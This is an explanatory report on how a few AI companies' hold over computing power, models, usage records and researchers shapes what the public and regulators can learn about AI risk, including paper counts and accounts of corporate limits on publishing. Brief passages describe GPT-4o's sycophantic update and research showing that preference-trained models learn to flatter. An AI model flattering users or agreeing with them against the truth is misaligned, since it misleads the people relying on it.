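# Corporate concentration in AI research and what the public can know about AI risk

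## Who has the means to study advanced AI

A handful of companies build almost all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The same companies hold much of what anyone would need to study these models. Governments have to decide what to do about the models' risks, such as the risk that one helps a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers in universities, public agencies and charities also investigate these risks, but with far fewer resources than the companies have.

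Research capacity is the computing power, data, staff and access to models that a study needs. It is concentrated when a few organisations hold a large share of it. How concentrated AI research capacity is depends a good deal on which of these one measures.

According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, universities and companies shared AI research for decades before a small number of firms recently began to dominate it. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the change in a 2023 article in *Science*, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces. Companies made 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or jointly with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Much of this is due to money. Thompson told MIT Sloan,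 MIT's business school, that academics were getting "priced out". Industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while the United States government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion. In drug research, by contrast, private funding and public or charitable funding have been roughly equal in recent decades.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson worried about losing outside checks, because academics with neither access to company systems nor the resources to build rival ones would have little to say about how industry's models behave. They asked for enough capability outside the companies to audit those models or build alternatives in the public interest, but did not ask for universities to regain any particular share of research.

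### Computing power

Training and running large models takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of the total performance of AI supercomputers rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines.

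OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, while Google and Meta own chips but use many of them for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, though this estimate is more tentative than the institute's usual work. OpenAI's share was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia GPU used here as the unit of measurement. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips.

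Frontier developers do not yet use all of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, and the world's AI computing power about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a joint share of 20% and both grew at OpenAI's pace, they would use around 80% of the world's AI computing power within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration rather than a forecast.

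For now, outsiders could rent many chips if they had the money, but most lack it. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% reported no budget for cloud computing. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied about 6,500 papers on foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract the hardware details and surveyed 229 first authors as a check. The median accepted paper also used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more, and companies dominated the top of the range in processing power.

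Limited access to GPUs restricts what a university group can find out. Nearly half of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified studied finished models in operation. Only 13% dealt with pre-training, the long and costly first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, and pre-training was the only topic on which researchers used significantly more GPUs than on others. A group with four GPUs can query a finished model or adapt a small one, but it cannot train a frontier model twice, with and without a particular body of text, to see whether leaving out the text removes a dangerous ability.

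Resources also vary widely between universities. In the survey data that Allen and Taufer use, annual research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. Public computing programmes only partly reduce this inequality. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on shared national machines. In Australia, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one GPU for every three users.

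The main American effort to widen access is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that lends computing power and other tools to researchers. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. By comparison, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to press accounts cited by Epoch AI.

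### Models and the records of their use

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies working alone made 87, or 91.6%. Universities made one by themselves and five jointly with companies. OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The count uses a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation, so it doesn't include every model. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked at the largest models instead, so an exact comparison with 2021 is impossible, but there is no sign that industry's lead has shrunk.

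Outsiders still have some form of access to many of these models. For 45 of the 95, the developer offered an API, a paid programming interface that lets outsiders send inputs to a model and receive outputs without seeing its inner workings. Others were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and alter. Hao and colleagues found that academic researchers rely on open-weight models, and that Meta's Llama models were the most used of all. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

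Even so, a downloaded model does not come with a record of how it was trained. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it fully open for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of the most expensive systems.

Usage records are the logs of prompts, answers, errors and user behaviour that a company collects from a deployed product. Whoever runs the service holds them. Cloud companies also run some developers' models for their own customers, so Microsoft, for example, may hold part of the record for OpenAI's models. An academic who pays for an API sees only their own prompts and the replies, not what other users typed. Open-weight models that people run on their own machines leave no central record.

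Pre-deployment research tests a model before it is put into use, and requires the model and some chips. Usage logs matter most for post-deployment research, which studies how people use the model, and they are hard to replace. A well-funded university could quickly rent ten thousand GPUs, but there is no market where it could buy a year of ChatGPT conversations.

### Researchers

The share of new AI PhDs in North America who go into industry has recently fallen. The *Science* article reported a rise from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, and Stanford HAI shows the share peaking at 77% in 2022 and falling to 65% in 2024 (63% if one includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work). Over those two years, the number who joined companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number who took academic posts rose from 79 to 145. Government recruited nine in 2024. Stanford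 HAI concludes that the shift towards academia challenges the idea of an academic "brain drain".

Companies hire established academics as well as new graduates. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006, and in 2026 companies have also been recruiting from well outside computer science. Celia Ford named several of these recruits in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, published in June 2026 in Transformer, a newsletter about AI. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had gone to Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to OpenAI. Ford put the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at between $80,000 and $124,000; an entry-level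 research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. These examples cannot show whether such moves are common, but they do show that companies are hiring people whose academic subject was the effect of AI on society, who would not appear in a table of computer science PhDs.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A knowledge deficit is something the public or regulators need to know about a risk but do not. It may be unstudied, unpublished or unverifiable. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives an example of each from OpenAI and Google.

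The public doesn't know about some risks because nobody has studied them. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. The company's testing had missed the problem, so it had no finding to publish.

When a company publishes nothing about a risk, outsiders cannot tell whether it has withheld its findings or never studied the risk. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. During those weeks, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had found a problem, found nothing or run no tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, which is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

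A public claim is unverifiable when outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI published results of its biological-risk tests on the model o1-preview, but an independent analyst who reviewed them could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice questions whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

Concentration and secrecy are separate issues, even though the companies with the most research capacity are also rather secretive at present. A single dominant firm could publish every test and open its logs to any qualified researcher, and the public could learn as little from fifty small firms that guarded their results as from one large firm that did the same. Meta is among the largest owners of AI chips in the world, and it also gave academics the models they use most. Researchers at 611 academic institutions wrote about three quarters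 of the papers that Hao and colleagues gathered, yet only 16.5% of all the papers stated how many GPUs the work had used. Most of these academics had no product to protect, and they probably left the information out partly because most conferences did not require it.

### From concentration to ignorance

Concentration might still limit public knowledge of AI risk in several ways. A useful check on each is to imagine the same capacity spread over many more organisations and ask whether the public would then know more.

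Concentration limits public knowledge most directly when one company holds all the evidence. If one company runs the chatbot that most people use, only that company can see how often its users show signs of distress, and if it stays silent, the public has no other source. Spreading those users over fifty companies would not make any company's logs public, but each company could decide to publish, and one that did could embarrass the rest. Nobody knows enough even to guess how large that effect is.

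Companies also choose which questions to study. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cite earlier work that found that AI researchers in the private sector specialise in methods that need much data and computing power, at the expense of research on the social and ethical implications of AI. They compare this with the drug industry's neglect of diseases in poorer countries. Academics could in principle study whatever companies neglect, and it is less clear how companies would influence their choices. Among the minority of papers in which Hao and colleagues found funding details, 86% had government money and 29% had corporate money, so corporate funding alone does not determine what academics study. A risk can also go unstudied with no company involved, if public funders have a similar influence. Allen and Taufer suspect they do, because where promotion depends on grants, faculty may reasonably study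 what is fundable rather than what they think most important.

Hiring is a third possibility. Ford argues that every expert industry hires is lost to public and non-profit research, that some topics will remain off limits to those who go, and that even academics who merely hope for a job may soften their criticism. She likens this to the revolving door between regulators and the firms they regulate. Concentration matters because few employers can offer a close view of a frontier model. If she is right, critics should fall silent or change their views after joining, but a list of appointments cannot show whether they do. Ford also notes that employees of the leading AI companies are surprisingly open for now, even in criticizing their employers.

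A company that owns a model decides who may examine it, when and on what terms. A researcher who depends on an API can lose the account. If there were many comparable models, a researcher could go elsewhere when one company refused access, but with only three or four there may be nowhere else to go. Two often discussed remedies are safe harbours and embedded evaluators. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers from penalties for good-faith research, or companies from penalties for good-faith disclosure. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and Shakeel Hashim recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access customer by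 customer.

### The case for large laboratories

Some people who know the field well think that concentration helps the public learn about AI risk, or at least that breaking it up would not. They argue partly that only large companies can do certain studies, such as experiments on how a frontier model's training shapes its behaviour, or searches for rare harms among a very large number of users. Some abilities and faults appear only in very large models, so a world of small laboratories might not detect them until someone built a large model. Companies have also provided much of the equipment academics use, including open-weight models and free software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. All of this is true, but it establishes only that large firms can produce knowledge, not that they publish it.

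One can also overstate how much computing power helps researchers. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more of it tend to produce more cited work, but a 2026 study of papers from leading language processing conferences is titled *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. Academia still wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with industry's 11%, by Stanford HAI's count. If outsiders know little about a given risk, a lack of computing power may not be the reason.

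A government can supervise five companies far more easily than five hundred, and the White House held back GPT-5.6 by dealing with just one. That example is limited evidence, though, because Hashim, who welcomed the intervention, also complained that the government had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. A government that lacks its own staff and tests has to rely on the company's evidence. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Only nine new AI PhDs a year go into government across the United States and Canada, so it is hard to see who else would evaluate the companies' models.

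Dean Ball, whom Ford quotes, explains that he joined OpenAI because one cannot witness the leading edge of AI without "going in", and because decisions that companies make out of public view will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. If he is right, university experts are independent partly because they do not know very much. Ford grants some of this, and adds that academics have perverse incentives of their own. But an insider's understanding helps the public only when the insider is free to share it.

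Whether concentration causes ignorance is therefore a question about particular cases. If outsiders failed to find something because they lacked money or machines, the distribution of research capacity was at fault. If the company had the answer and kept it back, the fault was secrecy, though concentration may have made the secret easier to keep. If nobody had looked, inside or outside, it was neglect. Tobacco, medicines, social media and aviation have all been through versions of this, and the same five questions fit them and AI alike:

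- Who held the evidence?
- What did people inside the organisation know?
- What could outsiders find out for themselves?
- How and when did the rest come out?
- What rule changed afterwards?

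## What companies and universities publish about AI risk

Published papers are the part of AI research that outsiders can examine most easily. Anyone can count them, see who wrote them and work out which risks they cover. But a count leaves out unpublished research, so outsiders also need to know how companies decide what their staff may release.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared papers from five companies and six American universities. The researchers work with the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit. They concluded that companies increasingly study models before deployment rather than after, that several high-risk uses of AI get very little attention, and that growing corporate concentration "could deepen knowledge deficits". A peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in 2026,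 uses the same sample and reaches much the same conclusions, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Counting the papers

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind (which here includes the rest of Google), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free database of research, for work from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", the design behind most language models. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other material.

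Strauss and colleagues then looked for papers on safety and reliability among the 9,439. About half contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "risk" and "evaluation". They used one of OpenAI's language models to identify, from the titles and abstracts of that half, the papers that were really about making AI safer or more reliable, which left 1,178. They also used the model to sort these into eight categories, such as alignment (training a model to behave as people intend), ethics and bias, and privacy and security. The category counts are approximate because the paper names three different OpenAI models for this job in different places and describes no check of the sorting against human readers.

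Many AI papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divide the credit for each paper by author. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. An author with two employers counts for only one of them. After this adjustment, the universities have 3,578 papers and the companies have 1,527. The remaining credit goes to co-authors elsewhere.

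The sample has large gaps. It excludes system cards, so a company could publish a great deal in them about a model's dangers without adding to its count of papers. Nobody searched Meta's website, so the count of 64 papers for Meta is probably too low. The sample leaves out charities, government institutes and Chinese companies, and six well-funded universities represent all of academia. The search terms may also have matched irrelevant work, such as engineering papers on electrical transformers, which would make the universities look less interested in AI risk than they are.

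### Whose papers other researchers cite

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies, but other researchers cited the companies' papers 119,845 times and the universities' papers 78,858 times, an average of 78 citations per company paper and 22 per university paper. Even when Strauss and colleagues allowed for differences in topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times a university paper's odds of being among the most cited 1%.

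Most of the companies' lead comes from Google DeepMind. Its papers have 69,453 citations, more than those of the four most cited universities combined. The other four companies have 50,392 in total, well behind the universities. A single famous paper can also change these totals substantially. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data omit about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

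In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. Of the three, only Google DeepMind also dominates in number of papers. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This counts against the view that companies simply neglect safety, but the category is broad. It includes work to make models more dependable, which companies would want to do for their customers anyway.

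The two groups differ more in what they study. Companies' most cited safety work is on alignment and testing, while universities account for most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already counted safety papers, as had Oscar Delaney and colleagues, who included only technical safety research done before deployment. Strauss and colleagues think their own results broadly confirm these earlier ones.

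Strauss and colleagues think the emphasis on testing leaves some harms undetected. Someone has to write a test's questions and label the right answers beforehand, so tests can only detect failures that researchers already know how to measure. They would miss a harm that nobody expected or one that builds up over months of use. Strauss and colleagues had two language models estimate how much of the testing research dealt in any substantial way with models in real use, and the estimates ranged from 15% to 35%. The models left many papers unclassified, but the proportion was about the same for universities as for companies.

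### Papers on high-risk uses

Each safety paper could go into only one of the eight categories, so several papers on sycophancy ended up under alignment. To find work on particular dangers, Strauss and colleagues therefore also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight areas where they thought the stakes were high. Matches made up 217 of the universities' 3,578 papers (6%) and 67 of the companies' 1,527 (4%).

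The last column of the table shows how many papers the companies would have written in each area if they had devoted the same share of their output to it as the universities did.

| Area | Universities | Companies | Companies, at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |
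| Effects on behaviour, such as sycophancy and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The columns add up to 220 and 70 rather than 217 and 67, perhaps because a few papers fall under two headings. In their text, Strauss and colleagues also give the universities 57 medical papers instead of 53. Neither difference matters much. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the group's own summary, contains a more serious error. It presents the 4% as a share of companies' safety research and concludes that the other 96% stops before deployment. The 4% is actually a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, including papers unrelated to safety.

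If the companies had written about these high-risk subjects at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers on them, 26 more than they did. The two groups' combined total would have risen from 284 to 310 out of 5,105 papers, or from 5.6% to 6.1%. If universities took over all of the companies' research and kept their present habits, the public would gain about five papers a year on these subjects. Most of the gap that worries Strauss and colleagues therefore exists because both companies and universities neglect these subjects.

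The difference between companies and universities varies by topic. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and a chatbot that makes things up or writes faulty code is bad for business. Excluding accuracy, companies published 46 papers, compared with the 82 they would have published at the universities' rate. Almost all of that shortfall is in medicine, misinformation and finance. Three of the six universities have medical schools whose staff routinely write about hospitals, so the gap in medicine can be explained without assuming that companies are avoiding the subject. The misinformation gap is harder to explain. Companies published on misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate, even though they can see people using their models to write spam or propaganda and universities mostly cannot.

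It is also unclear what share would be enough, and Strauss and colleagues offer no standard. Six per cent may be too low, but most papers on generative AI propose new methods or apply old ones, and a paper on faster training need not discuss phishing.

The keyword search makes the count too high in one way and too low in another. The count is too high because a paper on whether a language model can summarise financial news counts as a finance paper even if it contains nothing about risk. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were also in the safety and reliability group. Applying such percentages to all eight areas gives about 114 safety papers among the 290 in the table, or roughly 2% of what the two groups published.

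On the other hand, the search misses papers that use different words. Strauss and colleagues list "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" as their terms for medicine, so the search could miss a paper about patients and diagnosis. Their behavioural terms include "sycophancy", "persuasion" and "addictive". They report that none of the papers they found dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but a study of lonely people who talk to a chatbot every night might contain none of those terms. If the search misses such papers equally often in both groups, the comparison between 6% and 4% is still valid, although both figures are too low.

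### Why universities publish little on them too

Universities publish little on these subjects, even though they have no chatbot customers to lose. Strauss and colleagues think this is partly because academics lack data. Companies hold the usage records, safety incident reports and internal test results. Academics who collaborate with a company usually get only limited access, and they need its approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to open their usage records to outside researchers and give auditors and regulators more access.

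If they are right, the comparison with universities is unfair to universities and understates the harm of concentration. Academics might have written far more than 217 papers if they had been able to see how people use these products, so the companies that hold the records could be partly to blame for the neglect.

The figures only partly support this explanation. Records of real conversations ought to help most with research on sycophancy, persuasion and similar effects. Yet about 0.4% of papers dealt with these effects both at companies, which have the records, and at universities, which lack them. The comparison is rough, because the group includes only six company papers, but it suggests that having the records is not enough to produce published research. Studying accuracy doesn't require them, because anyone with access to a model can ask it questions and check the answers. But only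 0.8% of university papers dealt with accuracy, half the companies' rate, so academics seem to leave some subjects alone for reasons other than missing data.

One reason academics neglect the same problems could be that they follow the companies. Company papers are cited so often that they may influence which problems academics find interesting, so neglect across the whole field might still begin with a few firms. Strauss and colleagues suspect something like this. They say companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release, rather than as a statistical fault that shows up in use. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In their account, this preoccupation shaped corporate research and later reached universities through research centres at Berkeley and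 Stanford.

However, academics did not always follow the companies, and universities kept publishing about ethics and bias after companies lost interest. If philosophical concern about existential risk moved research towards alignment, the size of the companies isn't the cause, since many small laboratories could share that concern. Paper counts cannot separate these influences from more ordinary ones, such as what funders will pay for.

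A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people has a stronger duty than a university department to find out how the chatbot affects them, even if both neglect that research equally.

More published research would not always have helped. In 2023 Anthropic researchers published evidence that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that models trained on people's preferences learn to flatter. OpenAI still released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025. According to the AI Disclosures Project, some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the update before release, but the company gave more weight to user trials comparing versions of the model. OpenAI later wrote that it had no deployment tests specifically for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process.

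The AI Disclosures Project blames the hasty release on competition for market share. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks OpenAI made an honest technical mistake, since its culture focuses more on giving users good answers than on keeping them hooked. A rival had published the relevant finding well over a year earlier, but outsiders did not know what OpenAI's own research on emotional reliance had found.

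### Google's review of sensitive topics

To tell whether a company has withheld findings or never had any, outsiders depend largely on internal documents and on employees who talk to reporters.

Large companies routinely check their scientists' papers for trade secrets. In 2020 Google added another check, which Reuters described that December in an article Business Recorder published as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Researchers had to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before working on any of dozens of "sensitive" topics, including China, COVID-19, the oil industry, self-driving cars, systems that recommend content and bias in Google's own services. Google told research staff on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Three employees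 said the policy began in June 2020.

Reuters found three papers that changed after company reviewers intervened. The first was about recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos on Google's YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. A draft included concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says that they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and it does not mention YouTube or any other Google product.

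The second paper was on understanding foreign languages. A source told Reuters that, at the reviewers' request, the researchers had softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The third paper reported that a language model can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and eventually removed a passage on how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Google published the rest.

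The three changes were not equally harmful. Readers of the third paper still learned that models can repeat private data, and any lawyer could work out why that matters. A company might also reasonably object to computer scientists giving legal opinions in its name. The changes to the paper on recommendation systems were worse, because they replaced the authors' worries with something close to the opposite, and readers had no way to tell.

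Google declined to comment on the Reuters article. Earlier that month its head of AI, Jeff Dean, had defended the company after the departure of Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on how language models could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google said she had resigned. Dean objected that the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. He also said Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process, because too many checks could become cumbersome. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

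Mitchell and three other Google researchers told Reuters that the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms. Mitchell said that if researchers could not publish for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, this was "a serious problem of censorship".

Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that two months later Google promised to streamline its process for publishing research, and Dean apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's exit. Google did not release the findings of its internal inquiry. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says the company updated the review process to increase "consistency and transparency", but does not describe the new rules, which Google could still change at any time.

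### Google DeepMind's embargoes

Google merged DeepMind, its British AI laboratory, with its research group Google Brain in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged laboratory had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and had to wait six months before releasing certain papers.

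Much of this protects commercial secrets. A rival that reads about a new training method can copy it, and delaying its publication by six months keeps little, if any, knowledge of risk from the public. But staff told the Financial Times that DeepMind also blocked papers in which Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, did worse than its competitors. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind sometimes blocked papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, for fear of seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies.

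The papers about rivals bear most directly on concentration. Competition should help the public by giving each company a reason to find faults in the others' products. But a few large firms that expect to deal with one another for years may prefer not to criticize each other. That restraint would be harder to maintain if fifty laboratories had the skill to find such faults. It is unclear from accounts of the Financial Times article how many papers DeepMind blocked to avoid criticizing rivals, or whether it told the other companies privately about the weaknesses.

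DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with the academic world, according to ITdaily, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. It also told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. One former DeepMind scientist said the company now cared more about products and less about research for the public good, and another person called a ban on publishing "a career killer" for a researcher. Staff who leave for that reason take their knowledge with them, but they may not be free to publish it elsewhere.

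Strauss and colleagues find that Google DeepMind published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, which is consistent with the stricter rules. Excluding Meta, its decline was the steepest of all the organisations they studied. They suggest competition as a cause, but they take that suggestion from the Financial Times, so it doesn't corroborate the newspaper. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less. The three universities had no commercial model like Gemini to protect, and some of the drop may come from the way the database collects papers. By January 2026, the news outlet Semafor was describing a wider change in the industry in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, which mentions companies keeping research private that they might once have shared.

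### OpenAI's economic research

The dispute at OpenAI was over how AI will affect jobs. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing its economists' negative findings, and that at least two of the economists had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) repeats WIRED's account of his farewell message, in which he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". He then joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

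The economists' place in the company gives some weight to his complaint. Their head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane became known for managing political scandals for President Bill Clinton. Chatterji's team had recently published an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. If a company publishes findings about its product's benefits but withholds those about its drawbacks, readers get a false overall impression even if each paper is accurate.

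OpenAI denies that it suppressed research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024, and that the team's analysis covered possible disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's complaint in a message to staff, writing that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for the outcomes of the technology it released. This can be read as a promise to fix problems as well as describe them, or as a reason to consider the company's interests before publishing, which is roughly what Cunningham objected to. A university economist who found that AI destroys jobs would not have the same reason to hold back, because the economist would not be responsible for an AI product.

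Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, had left OpenAI with a similar complaint before Cunningham, in October 2024. He said OpenAI was so prominent, and its publications were reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. This is a milder charge than censorship, since a company can slow down its researchers by having too many people read their drafts. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team he had led, AGI Readiness, and moving its economists to Chatterji.

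WIRED's account of internal messages relies on unnamed sources and a reporter's interpretation. No withheld study was released with it, so readers cannot compare what OpenAI's economists found with what they published, as Reuters could with Google's drafts. The evidence against Google is therefore stronger, though older.

OpenAI also has less control over what the public can learn about AI's effect on jobs than about some other subjects, because governments collect employment figures. Outside economists have already used such evidence to argue that AI is harming young people's job prospects. Companies also disagree about what to say publicly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of office work. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would benefit it.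 Whatever Anthropic's motives, Amodei raised a risk that OpenAI's economists reportedly found difficult to write about, although his warnings can't replace data.

### How many papers never appear

Nobody outside these companies knows how common such interference is. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, and Reuters identified three that reviewers had altered. Interference may have been rare, or Reuters may have found only the cases its sources knew about. Calculating a rate would require a list of the studies that companies began, including those that researchers dropped because they expected trouble.

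Without such a list, one cannot tell how much of the companies' shortfall in the Strauss figures comes from neglect and how much from secrecy. The companies published 67 papers, only 26 fewer than they would have published at the universities' rate. If reviewers at five companies together stopped about five papers a year, that would explain the whole difference.

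## What AI companies disclose by choice and by law

Companies tell outsiders about their models through research papers, system cards, usage policies and answers to questionnaires. Until August 2025, almost all of this was voluntary. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require some of it, but much of the required information goes to officials rather than the public.

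### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they make public about their most important model. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and several other universities published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The index has 100 indicators, each a question about what the company has disclosed, and each worth one point.

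*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators covering what went into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how the company distributes it, who uses it and with what effects.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies answered the questions themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent, which often found information they had missed. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the rest by discussion, then sent every company its results. Companies replied with corrections and new information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

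Indicator 21, a typical example, measures whether a company discloses the amount of computing used in the model's final training run. To get the point, the company must report the amount in suitable units, usually floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), to at least one significant figure. The amount must cover every stage of training, and the company must explain how it measured or estimated it.

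Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains IBM's answer on the computing used for Granite 3.0 8B, one of its language models. IBM multiplied 832,102 hours of GPU time by a measured 6.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per GPU-hour to get 5.66 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, received the point for this question.

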